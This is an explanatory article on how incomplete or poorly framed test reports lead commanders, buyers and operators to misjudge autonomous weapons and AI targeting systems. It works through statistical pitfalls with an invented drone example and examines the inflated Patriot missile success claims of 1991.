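# How Inadequate Test Reports Cause Misplaced Trust in Autonomous Systems

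## What is an evaluation report, and who acts on it?

An evaluation report is testers' account of what they tested, what they found and what the findings mean for a decision. Armed forces, regulators and companies rely on these reports to judge autonomous systems, machines that choose and carry out actions without continuous human control. Few people who command, buy or use these machines ever see them tested.

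The commander of an air defense battery may have to decide whether to switch on its missile system's automatic mode. In this mode, the system tracks objects in the sky, classifies them and fires at those it classifies as threats, while the crew watches and can still stop a launch. Incoming missiles may leave too little time to do all this by hand, but the system could also misclassify a friendly aircraft and kill the people in it. The commander did not attend the trials and cannot repeat them, so must rely on a report or, more likely, a briefing slide based on one, where the words "93% accurate" stand out. The headline result is the one figure or verdict, like this one, that most readers take away from a report. Whether it is a good reason to switch the mode on depends on details that the slide may leave out: what the testers flew past the radar, which software they ran, who sat at the consoles,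 and what they counted as accurate.

### Autonomous systems and their tests

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes autonomy as delegation, in which people hand a task to a machine that then performs it without outside control. AI is only one way to build such a machine. Máté, Perez-Palacin and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Model of Operationalizable Trustworthiness for Autonomous Systems* (2026), give the example of a rule-based autopilot, which is autonomous without any AI, and of a recommendation engine, which uses AI but is not autonomous. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system more narrowly, as one that, once active, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. This definition includes weapons that a supervising crew can override, so it covers the battery in automatic mode.

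Testing matters more when a task is delegated to a machine. If an aircraft pulls to the left, a pilot can correct for it even if testers missed the problem. When the machine acts alone, nobody is there to make the correction, so the Department of Defense warns that responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. It also warns that the performance of "black box" components, whose inner workings people cannot follow, is unknown in any situation that nobody tested.

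The test article is the exact version and configuration of the system that the testers examined. If the manufacturer changes the classification software after the trials, the battery in the field is no longer the test article, even though the radar and the launchers look the same. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI agent with a lasting memory can differ from its test article within a week, without any declared update.

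Military testers distinguish developmental from operational testing. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults during design and check the system against its specification. The agency developing the weapon normally runs or manages this testing, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In operational testing, typical users work the system under realistic conditions so that evaluators can judge whether it does its job in a mission. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing and evaluation as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" and the evaluation of its results. For the battery, a developmental test might check whether the radar picks up a target of a given size at the range in the contract. An operational test would put an ordinary crew in the control van at night, with an enemy jamming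 the radar and friendly jets returning to base, because a system that meets its entire specification can still fail when such a crew uses it.

### From data to a decision

Richard and colleagues separate the steps between the first trial and the purchase, which people often lump together as "testing". Testing produces data about how the system behaves under stated conditions. Evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria. An authority, usually outside the test organization, then decides whether to field the system (give it to units for real use), weighing the evaluators' judgment alongside operational need, cost and schedule.

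Suppose the battery's system classified 93 of 100 test tracks correctly. That count is test data. Evaluators judge whether 93 is good enough, and their answer will depend on whether the system mistook seven weather balloons or seven friendly jets for missiles. Whether to field the system is a separate decision. A government that expects missile attacks next month might field a system that its evaluators rate poorly, and might be right to. So a bad outcome in the field does not by itself show that the report was at fault. The testers may have collected poor data, the evaluators may have misjudged good data, or the decision-makers may have read a sound evaluation and gone ahead anyway.

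A justified conclusion about a system has three parts, as Richard and colleagues describe it. A claim states what must hold for the system to be acceptable for its intended use, for instance that the automatic mode will fire on friendly aircraft no more than once in some large number of encounters. Evidence is whatever the testers observed that bears on the claim. An argument explains why observations under test conditions support a claim about the system in the field. (Engineers sometimes write out all three in a structured document, the assurance case.)

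The argument matters more than readers tend to notice. Testers examine a particular article under particular conditions, at the points they chose to sample and with the measures they chose to use. Each of these has to resemble the field before the result applies there. If the testers flew only slow transport aircraft past the radar, somebody has to explain why the result should hold for fighters. Richard and colleagues also write that confidence has no basis without evidence, and that testers who lack a claim gather data that satisfy a procedure but inform nobody's judgment. Without a sound argument, the system appears assured, but nobody has examined the inference from the evidence to the claim. This last failure is their main concern for AI agents in military command.

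A recent case shows how easily people skip the claim and the argument. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight. This commits it to producing and judging data, but leaves open which claims the tests should support and why results from a trial should hold once the agents are at work in a headquarters.

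### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's state of mind, while trustworthiness is how far people can rely on a system for a given task under given conditions. Máté and colleagues note that users may not trust a sound system if they cannot assess it, and that they may trust a system that does not deserve it.

*Developing AI Trust* (2024), an article for people who test military AI, defines trust as giving someone or something else power over some of one's goals, in the belief that one could not have done better alone. The commander who switches on the automatic mode does this. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Too much trust leads the commander to leave the mode on in conditions where the system is likely to err, while too little leaves the crew doing by hand, and perhaps worse, a job that the machine does well. A report should therefore help people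 calibrate their trust, which can mean lowering it when the system is poor. The article observes that vendors and contractors generally have an interest in maximizing trust, which is one reason not to leave the reporting to them.

Testers cannot measure a system's trustworthiness once and for all, because it depends on the setting and the people involved. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) builds this into its definition. A system is trustworthy to the extent that, when used correctly, it dependably does its job well and avoids doing undesirable things, and to the extent that the people meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly. Some machines that work well on the bench fail the condition about people. Tate's example is a self-driving car that suddenly needs its driver to act decisively after hours of boredom. People are very bad at this,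 so the car is not trustworthy, however good its software is.

Tate also cites AI systems that interpret medical images. In controlled experiments, these systems improved physicians' ability to identify cancers. In clinical practice, they raised costs without improving detection rates, and some patients' outcomes were worse. The proposed explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are part of an experiment. If that is right, the experiments accurately showed how physicians used the software in a laboratory but poorly predicted how they would use it in a clinic.

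The Department of Defense's guidebook differs slightly in treating trustworthiness as a feature of the system that can be measured more objectively than people's trust. It leaves differences between individuals for military leaders to manage through education and training. *Developing AI Trust* also treats trustworthiness as a property of the system, but a "context-relative and dynamic" one that varies with the goals of the person relying on it, the environment, the constraints and the level of risk. In practice, a test result from one crew on one range describes only that crew and range either way, whether the crew is counted as part of the system or part of its surroundings.

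So no report can certify an autonomous system in general. At most, it can support a claim about how well a specific version performs a specific task, with certain kinds of users and under certain conditions. Tate accordingly writes of authorities having enough justified confidence to authorize use "in specified contexts", rather than calling a system safe without qualification. Some doubt remains even within those contexts. According to the UK government's *Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, assurance provides confidence but guarantees neither trustworthiness nor complete safety.

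### What the commander, the buyer and the user need

A commander needs to know when to rely on the system. An average performance figure is not enough, because the commander has to make that decision under specific conditions. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, good testing can identify the conditions in which the system performs effectively, those in which it is ineffective or unsafe, and those in which its performance is unknown. The unknown conditions are the easiest to leave out of a report, because a gap in the test data does not look like a finding, but they may be the most useful information a report can give the battery commander.

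A buyer needs to know whether the system is worth paying for. In military purchasing, that depends on its operational effectiveness and operational suitability. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) defines both terms. Operational effectiveness is the degree to which a unit with the system can carry out its missions in the presence of an enemy. Operational suitability is the degree to which the armed forces can keep the system working in the field, given factors such as its reliability, maintenance and training needs. A buyer can use an average, for example, to compare two rival systems that went through the same trials. Legislators are also buyers, indirectly, because they approve the funding.

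A user needs to know when to intervene. The crew at the consoles can stop a launch, but only if they can tell a doubtful track from a good one within seconds. According to *Developing AI Trust*, operators need to understand what the system is for and when they can expect it to work, and have less need to know exactly how it works. Operators can learn from a report which kinds of error to expect and what usually comes before them. But a report alone is not enough because, as Tate notes, appropriate reliance also depends on interface design, training and familiarization.

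A buyer might need little more than an accuracy figure, such as 93%, to choose between two radars, but that figure doesn't help the crew recognize the 7% of cases the radar gets wrong.

### Inadequate, misinformed and misleading reports

A report can fail its readers in three ways, and each calls for a different repair.

An inadequate report omits something the reader needs. Suppose the testers ran every trial without jamming but left this out of the report. The 93% figure is correct, but the commander, who expects jamming, cannot tell that it comes from easier conditions. The remedy is for the testers to state in the report that they tested without jamming.

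A misinformed report rests on false premises or a poor understanding of the system. For example, the testers may have assumed that friendly aircraft always broadcast a working identification signal, when in war some transmitters fail. Such a report can be wrong even if it is long and candid. Its writers cannot fix it by adding pages, because they do not know what they got wrong. Someone has to learn more about the system or the war in which it will be used.

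A misleading report encourages readers to draw a conclusion that its data do not support. For example, the main text may describe every test condition in full while the summary calls the system "93% accurate in combat", even though nobody has tested it in combat. To fix such a report, its writers need to correct the summary but not the data.

One report can have all these faults, and none of them requires anyone to lie. A report can be inadequate because a tired analyst had a page limit, or misinformed because an honest engineer had a mistaken model of the enemy.

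### The Pentagon test office

The US Congress had been trying to get reliable test reports for more than a decade before it created an office for the purpose. A National Academies history of defense testing starts with a 1971 law that required the Pentagon to report operational test results to Congress. The armed services were then ordered to assign operational testing to commands independent of both the developers and the eventual users. In a 1983 review of the services' joint tests, GAO still found unrealistic conditions and problems with analysis and reporting. It thought part of the cause might be that the test program was under the Pentagon's director for research and engineering.

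The same year, GAO told Congress that the data sheets it received on testing still left out results, conclusions and the systems' weaknesses, which made them inadequate reports in the sense used above. GAO also worried that decision-makers gave test results too little weight, under pressure from the perceived threat, long lead times and special interests. It supported a bill to create an independent director of operational testing, and Congress established the post in 1983. In an August letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), members of the armed services committees say the Senate voted 91–5 for the reform, and trace it to scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

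The U.S. Code makes the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the Pentagon test office) independent of the officials who develop and buy weapons. The President appoints a civilian as Director with the consent of the Senate, without regard to party. The Director can take a view directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The Director may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it, so the office does not judge tests it ran itself during design.

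The armed services' test agencies plan and run the operational tests. For the programs it oversees, the test office approves the test plans, analyzes the data independently and writes its own report. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 rules, that report goes to the Secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the armed services, the defense committees of Congress and the official who decides on the program. A major program may not go beyond limited early production until the Secretary and the committees have the report on its initial operational tests. The test office lost most of its staff in 2025 but still has these duties.

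Most of the readers on that list are buyers. The list does not include the battery commander or the crew, who depend on whatever the services pass down to them.

Independent oversight did not immediately make the reports reliable. In 1988, GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* found that operational test findings under the new office's oversight tended to be more favorable than performance in combat was likely to be. GAO's later testimony, *DOD Test and Evaluation*, found that every report the auditors reviewed contained incomplete or inaccurate information, and that most of the favorable overall assessments, whether of the tests or of the weapons, had no supporting evidence.

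## How can a report with correct numbers mislead its reader?

GAO's auditors found errors in the reports they reviewed, but a report can also mislead when all its numbers are correct, because a reader may use a number calculated to answer one question to answer a different one.

The drone in the example and all its test results are invented. The drone photographs vehicles from the air and classifies each one as a missile launcher or not. If it classifies one as a launcher, it alerts an operator, who looks at the picture and decides what to do next. An army is considering buying the drone, and the army's testers are honest and careful.

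### Averages across conditions

The testers give the drone 1,000 images of vehicles, 900 in clear weather and 100 in snow. It classifies 882 of the clear images correctly, or 98%. In snow it gets 50 right, or 50%, about what the testers would get by tossing a coin. The headline result combines the two:

(882 + 50) ÷ 1,000 = 93.2%

This is the drone's accuracy on a set of images with 10% snow, and the 10% may reflect nothing more than which photographs the testers had. Now suppose a brigade takes the drone to a place where half the scenes are snowy:

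(0.5 × 98%) + (0.5 × 50%) = 74%

The drone performs as it did in the test in each kind of weather, and only the mix of weather has changed. A brigade that knows the drone's accuracy in each kind of weather can work out its overall accuracy for any amount of snow. A brigade that knows only the 93.2% average cannot, because many pairs of figures have the same average.

The average can also mislead buyers comparing two drones. Suppose a rival drone scores 95% in clear weather and 80% in snow. On the same mix of images, its average is (0.9 × 95%) + (0.1 × 80%) = 93.5%, so the two drones look almost equal. Where half the scenes are snowy, the rival scores 87.5% and the first drone 74%.

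Project Maven, the Pentagon program that has used AI since 2017 to pick out objects in drone and satellite imagery, is a similar case. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, gives Maven's success rate in tests as about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. According to the summary, most of the training data comes from deserts, and the rate drops in other terrain. Bloomberg put it at about 30% in snow. An officer who knew only the 60% figure would underestimate Maven in some terrain and greatly overestimate it elsewhere.

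Testers could report every condition separately, but each condition would then have fewer images behind its result. With 50 correct answers in 100 snow images, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or about 10 percentage points either way. If only 10 of those images show snow at night and the drone gets 5 right, the margin grows to about 31 points, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Somebody has to judge which conditions are likely to matter in the mission and collect enough data on those.

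### Rare targets and false alarms

Even in clear weather, the 98% depends on which images the testers showed the drone. Of the 900 clear images, 225 showed launchers and 675 showed other vehicles. The drone flagged 214 of the launchers, a detection rate of 95%, and 7 of the other vehicles, a false alarm rate of 1%. Of its 221 alarms, 214 (97%) were therefore real. An operator who read this would have good reason to trust the alarms.

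The testers used so many launchers because they needed them to measure detection. On a real road launchers are rare. The base rate is how common the thing to be detected is among everything the system will meet, and here it might be 10 launchers among 10,000 vehicles. With the same detection and false alarm rates, the drone can expect:

Real alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

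Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 99.9) = 8.7%

So only about 9% of the alarms are real.

| | Clear-weather test | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 225 | 10 |
| Other vehicles | 675 | 9,990 |
| Launchers flagged | 214 | 9.5 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 7 | 99.9 |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Share of alarms that are real | 97% | 9% |

Accuracy has gone up because nearly all the vehicles are now easy cases that the drone correctly ignores. A broken drone that never raised an alarm would be even more accurate, at 99.9%. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) makes the same point with a model that is 99.99999% accurate but useless, because it always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack.

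Testers therefore use two other measures. Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds (95% for the drone), and precision is the share of alarms that are real. Recall stays the same when targets become rarer, as long as they are no harder to recognize, but precision can fall sharply. Some developers combine the two into an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The drone's F1 score is 0.96 in the test and 0.16 on the road. The Department of Defense objects to such scores because they treat precision and recall as equally important, which commanders rarely do. In its example, the manufacturer of a chemical-attack detector earns a bonus for attacks the detector catches. The manufacturer then penalizes missed attacks so heavily in training that the detector may give too many false alarms to be usable.

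A drone with 9% precision can still be useful, because the operator has to check about 109 pictures instead of 10,000 and will miss, on average, half a launcher. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's history of Maven, describes a somewhat similar case. In Maven's early use in Somalia, more than half of its detections were wrong, but during one live raid it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. Low precision becomes dangerous when the operator stops checking because the report gives a figure of 97%, or when the machine fires without waiting for a check.

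For half the alarms on the road to be real, the manufacturer would have to cut false alarms to 9.5 in 9,990, or about one in a thousand. The testers could not confirm such a low rate with 675 vehicles. They would need to test about 3,000 vehicles without a single false alarm.

### What thirty flights without a failure prove

The testers also fly the drone 30 times, counting a flight as a failure if the drone crashes or leaves its assigned area. The report correctly states that they observed no failures in 30 flights.

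Suppose the drone's true failure rate is p. Each flight then has a 1 − p chance of going well, and if the flights are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A drone that fails on one flight in twenty has a 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21% chance of completing 30 flights without a failure, so a clean record over 30 flights does little to rule out a failure rate of 5%.

How high could the failure rate be before a clean record became a real surprise? By convention, testers often count a result as surprising if it had no more than a 5% chance of happening. They therefore look for the p that satisfies

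(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 flights, 0.05^(1/30) is 0.905, so p is 0.095. The test is still compatible with a failure rate of 9.5%, or nearly one flight in ten. This is the upper bound at 95% confidence. If the true rate were 9.5% or more, 30 flights without a failure would occur at most 5% of the time. The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, which may be far lower, and it does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 9.5%.

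The same formula tells a buyer how much testing to ask for. To show 99% reliability at 95% confidence, the testers need enough flights that a drone with only 99% reliability would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

Since nobody can fly a tenth of a flight, the answer is 299 flights, all without failure. If one of them fails, the testers need 473 flights in total to support the same claim. (A handy approximation for clean records is that the bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials.)

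Engineers call such a record a success run, and the method long predates modern AI. The trade magazine Quality Digest gives the general formula, n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R), where n is the number of samples that must be tested without a failure, C is the confidence and R is the reliability. Its examples are 22 samples for 90% reliability at 90% confidence, and 59 for 95% at 95%. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997), a review of the theory, also covers a Bayesian version, in which the tester first assumes how likely each level of reliability is. If every level is equally likely beforehand, the upper bound on the failure rate after 30 clean flights is 1 − 0.05^(1/31), or 9.2%. The tester may then say that there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below this bound, if the starting assumption is reasonable. The two methods give nearly the same bound, and with either one, 30 flights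 are too few to support a claim of 99% reliability.

The problem gets worse when the testers split the flights by condition. If only 3 of the 30 took place in snow, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in snow is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. It is still true that the system flew 30 times without a failure, but a brigade in the mountains can learn almost nothing from that about how reliable the system is in snow.

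### Independent and representative trials

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that one flight's result doesn't make the same result more likely on the next. Suppose the testers made all 30 flights on six days, five a day, over the same valley. If the weather or the satellite signal determines whether the drone fails, flights on the same day will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, each day counts as a single trial, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. The correct bound is between 9.5% and 39%, but a reader can't tell where unless the testers report how they spread the flights.

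It is even easier to inflate the number of trials in simulation. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, a tester who replays one scenario 299 times has run only one trial, and a single success is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%. AI agents often vary from run to run, so replaying a scenario does provide some information about them. However, the Department of Defense warns testers of autonomous systems that repeating the same conditions gives some data on variability but does not show how a system performs across the situations it may meet.

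The trials also have to be representative, meaning that they resemble the flights the army will actually make. If all 30 test flights took place in clear weather and half the real ones will take place in snow, the bound of 9.5% applies to only half of them. The test is compatible with any failure rate in snow, up to 100%. The bound for all flights together is therefore

(0.5 × 9.5%) + (0.5 × 100%) = 54.8%

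Everyone expects the drone to complete at least some snowy flights without failing. That expectation comes from engineering knowledge or experience with similar drones, and the report should give the reasoning so that readers can judge it. More clear-weather flights would not help much, since even 10,000 would leave the overall bound at about 50%.

An enemy makes representative testing even harder because, unlike the weather, it can exploit the drone's weaknesses. An enemy who learns that snow confuses the drone will move launchers when it snows. The share of difficult cases in the field then depends partly on the drone's weaknesses, and test flights made beforehand cannot fully represent that.

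### Why results from AI components carry over poorly

With most machines, testers can use physics to predict performance between the conditions they tested. If an aircraft flies well at 500 meters and at 1,000 meters, it will almost certainly fly well at 750. The Department of Defense notes that even the exceptions are usually well known, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound. Testers have no such theory for machine-learning components, which derive their rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Small changes in the input can produce large changes in the output, and failures can occur anywhere in the operating range instead of mainly at its edges.

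In the design of experiments, a standard way of planning tests, testers choose a limited number of well-spaced conditions and use statistics to estimate performance in between. The method assumes that performance changes smoothly from one condition to the next. The Department of Defense concludes that the method tends to make machine-learning systems look more predictable than they are, and to miss their worst behavior. The department recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, testers search for failures, using the result of each test to choose the next.

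The Pentagon test office (DOT&E) favors the standard method more strongly. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) still advocates the design of experiments to get the most information from scarce resources and to quantify risk. It also says that live testing across all combat scenarios is not feasible, so testers need simulations, which they must check against live results. The two positions are compatible if testers use designed experiments to measure average performance and search for failures to find the worst case. But testers who run only designed experiments should not report that they have found the worst case.

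The formula for 30 flights does not depend on smoothness. If the testers could pick 299 flights at random from all those the army will ever make, and none failed, they could claim 99% reliability for an AI system as confidently as for a mechanical one. But they could not apply the result to conditions they had not sampled. The Department of Defense counts weather, terrain, background clutter, threats and friendly forces among the factors that matter, and estimates that these could combine in billions or trillions of ways.

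It also gives an example of an AI component passing its tests for the wrong reason. The vision software in an autonomous vehicle might learn to stop whenever it sees a certain shade of red. It would stop at every ordinary stop sign on the test track, but later it would also stop for a red jacket. Testers who cannot see how the software decides would have no reason to test it with a red jacket.

*Trustworthy Autonomy*, a 2020 study by Porter, McAnally and colleagues for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, treats this as the main obstacle to saying anything about untested situations. Porter and colleagues want testers to work out what drives a system's decisions, from its design or from early experiments, before relying on its test results. Proprietary restrictions can make this impossible, and in several programs they turned software that testers could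 otherwise have understood into a black box. Porter and colleagues also want testers to identify which features of a system will cause traditional methods to misinform decision-makers about risk. That is difficult too. When the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked weapons programs to report whether they involved AI, none replied, although the center's own count was several hundred. Porter and colleagues allow that budgets or politics may have influenced the silence. Still, a reader may not even know that a report is about a system that requires extra caution.

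An Air Force experiment shows how abruptly a result can stop applying when conditions change. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, reports that an experimental target-recognition program performed well when conditions were perfect. Its developers first gave it data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When they switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right about 25% of the time but still put its confidence at 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the account does not show which mattered most. But it does show that a system's confidence score can badly mislead an operator and is no substitute for a test.

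Later coverage also described this experiment's result differently. Air Force Times, which dates the experiment to 2021, wrote that the program scored roughly 25% "in real conditions". The Defense One account describes a test with a different sensor and viewing angle, and does not mention any use in the field.

### Faults of definition and wording

Suppose the drone flies past 100 launchers and flags 95 of them. For 80 of those, it gives a position accurate enough to act on, and for 60 of the 80, it does so before the launcher drives out of sight. A tester could honestly report a success rate of 95%, 80% or 60%. The manufacturer will prefer 95%, but a commander who wants to stop the launchers needs the 60% figure. The argument over how often Patriot missiles succeeded in the 1991 Gulf War was partly about what to count as a success. Testers should put their definition of success next to the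 number, since few readers will look for it in an appendix.

When a report omits a denominator, the reader has to guess what a number is a share of. "The drone found 19 launchers" is impressive if there were 20 and poor if there were 60. Percentages can have the same problem. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that Maven's software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. The 80% could be the share of objects that the software found or the share of its labels that were right. If the software found 80 of 100 objects and also raised 100 false alarms, 100 of its 180 detections, or 56%, would be wrong. So the 80% figure and Kraus's account that detections were wrong more than half the time could both be true of the same software, although they may describe different places and dates.

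A report can also mislead by omitting earlier attempts. Testers might start again after every failure and report only the run in which the drone completes 30 flights. A drone that fails on one flight in twenty has a 21% chance of doing this on any one attempt, and about a 70% chance (1 − 0.79⁵) of doing it at least once in five attempts. The sentence "30 flights without a failure" would be true, but the 9.5% bound on the failure rate would no longer apply, because the report leaves out the earlier attempts. Restarting is legitimate if the engineers really fixed something each time, but then the report should list the failures and the fixes.

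Some trials produce no clear result, because a camera fails or nobody can later establish what the vehicle was. Suppose that in 100 trials the testers confirm 60 successes and 10 failures and cannot classify the other 30. If they count the unclear trials as successes because nobody saw a failure, the success rate is 90%. If they leave them out, it is 60 ÷ 70, or 86%. If they count them as failures, it is 60%. Leaving them out assumes that the unclear trials went about as well as the others. Often they did not, since a blizzard that blinds the recording camera probably blinds the drone too. If the report gives all three rates, readers can see how much the result depends on the unclear trials.

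The drone the army receives may also differ from the one that was tested. If the manufacturer updated the software after the twentieth flight, the new version has only 10 flights behind it, and its bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%. The testers may have good reason to count the earlier flights, for instance because the update changed only the color of a menu, but they have to state it. With AI the changes can be larger and faster. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Maven's software was not suited to the country, to snow or to tanks. The Americans collected new imagery and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight. This was probably right, but any earlier test results then described software no longer in use.

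Performance can also drift without an update because the surroundings change. For systems that keep learning in the field, the Department of Defense says test results are only a snapshot. Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. People may barely notice the change until the vehicle has to cross brown ground.

Readers can easily mistake "no failures observed" for "safe". After 30 flights without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 9.5%, which would mean 95 failures if the army makes 1,000 flights a year. Even 299 clean flights are compatible with about 10 failures a year. Whether 10 is acceptable depends on what each failure does, which the statistics don't measure because a crash in an empty field and a crash into a school both count as one. The testers also counted only crashes and straying, so a drone that did neither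 but repeatedly flagged school buses as launchers would have no recorded failures.

### When one number is enough

A defense minister reviewing forty programs will not study a table of each system's results in snow, in darkness and under jamming, and a commander under attack has even less time. They can reasonably ask for one number, and for some decisions that is enough.

One number is enough to choose between two drones if one of them is at least as good in every condition. A third drone that scored 99% in clear weather and 70% in snow would beat the first drone, which scored 98% and 50%, in both conditions, so any average would rank the two correctly if both were tested on the same mix of images. The rival, which scored 95% and 80%, is worse than the first drone in clear weather but better in snow, so the choice between them depends on how much snow the army expects. An analyst can check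 whether one drone is at least as good in every condition before the minister sees the slide.

One number is also enough when the worst result already meets the requirement. If the army needs 70% accuracy everywhere, and the drone's lower confidence bound is above 70% in its worst relevant condition, results from the other conditions cannot change the decision. Likewise, a drone that gets half its answers wrong in snow is unsuitable for an Arctic brigade, no matter how accurate it is in sunshine.

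A planner deciding how many operators to assign can also work from one number, the 109 alarms that the drone will raise for every 10,000 vehicles, without knowing the drone's accuracy. Checking those alarms at two minutes each takes about 3 hours and 40 minutes.

In each of these cases, somebody first worked out what the decision depends on and then chose a number to fit. A commander deciding on a snowy night whether to believe the drone also needs only one number, but it should be the 50% figure rather than the 93.2%. The Department of Defense says that judging a model by the wrong metric can do more harm than having no metric.

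## Have overstated results led commanders to rely too much on autonomous weapons?

The US Army's Patriot missile system has the longest record on this question. In 1991 officials greatly overstated how well it had stopped Iraqi missiles, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing all three people aboard. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with the system, thinks the overstated success helped cause the shootdowns. The published summaries of two official inquiries support part of his account, but neither lists the 1991 claims as a cause.

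### What officials claimed in 1991

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and, typically, eight launchers. It has an automatic mode like that of the air defense battery described earlier, and a semi-automatic mode in which it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot. Engineers designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft. The Army later adapted it to engage short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive so fast that crews need the automatic mode.

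When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Patriot could not yet engage Iraq's extended-range Scud missiles. The Scuds flew at up to 7,200 feet per second, but the engineers had prepared for Soviet missiles that flew at no more than 5,900. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), GAO's testimony to Congress, credits the Army and its main contractor with changing the software in less than a week.

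Iraq began firing Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia in January 1991. On February 15, President George H. W. Bush visited the Raytheon factory that made the Patriot missile and said, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" According to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, Raytheon and the Army later lowered their claims substantially. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), a Congressional Research Service study, collects other official statements made during and after the war.

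| Date | Who made the claim | Share of Scuds stopped |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President Bush | 98% (41 of 42) |
| May 1991 | Les Aspin, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee | 89% in Saudi Arabia, 44% in Israel |
| February 1992 | The Army's Patriot project manager | About 70% overall: over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | The Army, after a reassessment | About 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel |

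These figures are based on different definitions of success. The project manager counted an engagement as a success if the Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead, or pushed it off course so that it landed outside the protected area. Project officials told GAO that an Israeli assessment had counted any explosion on the ground as a failure.

### How the project manager arrived at 70%

GAO's auditors traced the 70% to two documents. One was a large spreadsheet that a manager at the Army's Training and Doctrine Command had filled in from telephone calls to units in the Gulf and offices in the United States. In several instances, operators had reported destroying more warheads than there were missiles. Sometimes the telephone notes recorded a Scud as diverted but the spreadsheet listed it as destroyed, and some entries had no supporting notes. The manager told GAO that he had kept the spreadsheet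 so that he and his colleagues at the Air Defense School could follow the war, and that he had never meant it as an analysis of the Patriot's performance.

The other document was a draft report on ground damage by the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory. One engineer did the fieldwork, spending 5 days in Saudi Arabia in February 1991 and 19 in March. He reached each site days or weeks after the impact, by which time people had often filled in the crater and removed the debris. The draft included a photograph of a Scud's fuel tank mislabeled as a warhead that a Patriot had disabled. It covered about a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia, but the project manager cited it for all of them.

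The laboratory also assumed that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead in the air unless somebody found warhead damage on the ground. Some units never looked for damage, so the laboratory counted engagements as successes even when nobody had checked them. The same choice gave the drone a success rate of 90% instead of 60%.

Hildreth found that in about a fifth of the kills the Army claimed, the warhead could have landed in open or thinly populated country, where it might have exploded unseen. Some warheads may also have been duds, and eyewitnesses reported that some contained only concrete. A lack of damage on the ground was therefore weak evidence that a Patriot had worked.

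Operators' consoles also could not confirm that a Patriot had destroyed a warhead. A "probable kill" signal meant only that the Patriot had exploded near an object that the computer was tracking as a missile. Iraqi Scuds often broke up in flight, so the object could be a piece of debris. Yet the Army scored every engagement as a destroyed warhead, a diverted missile or a failure. Hildreth suggested adding the categories "probable kill", "probable miss" and "unknown".

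Hildreth also noticed that the Army expected Patriots to destroy Scuds because its own tests in the late 1980s and the months before the war had gone well. Hildreth doubted that those tests justified such confidence against Iraqi missiles. If the Army resolved unclear engagements in the Patriot's favor because of good test results, the combat record could not serve as an independent check on the tests.

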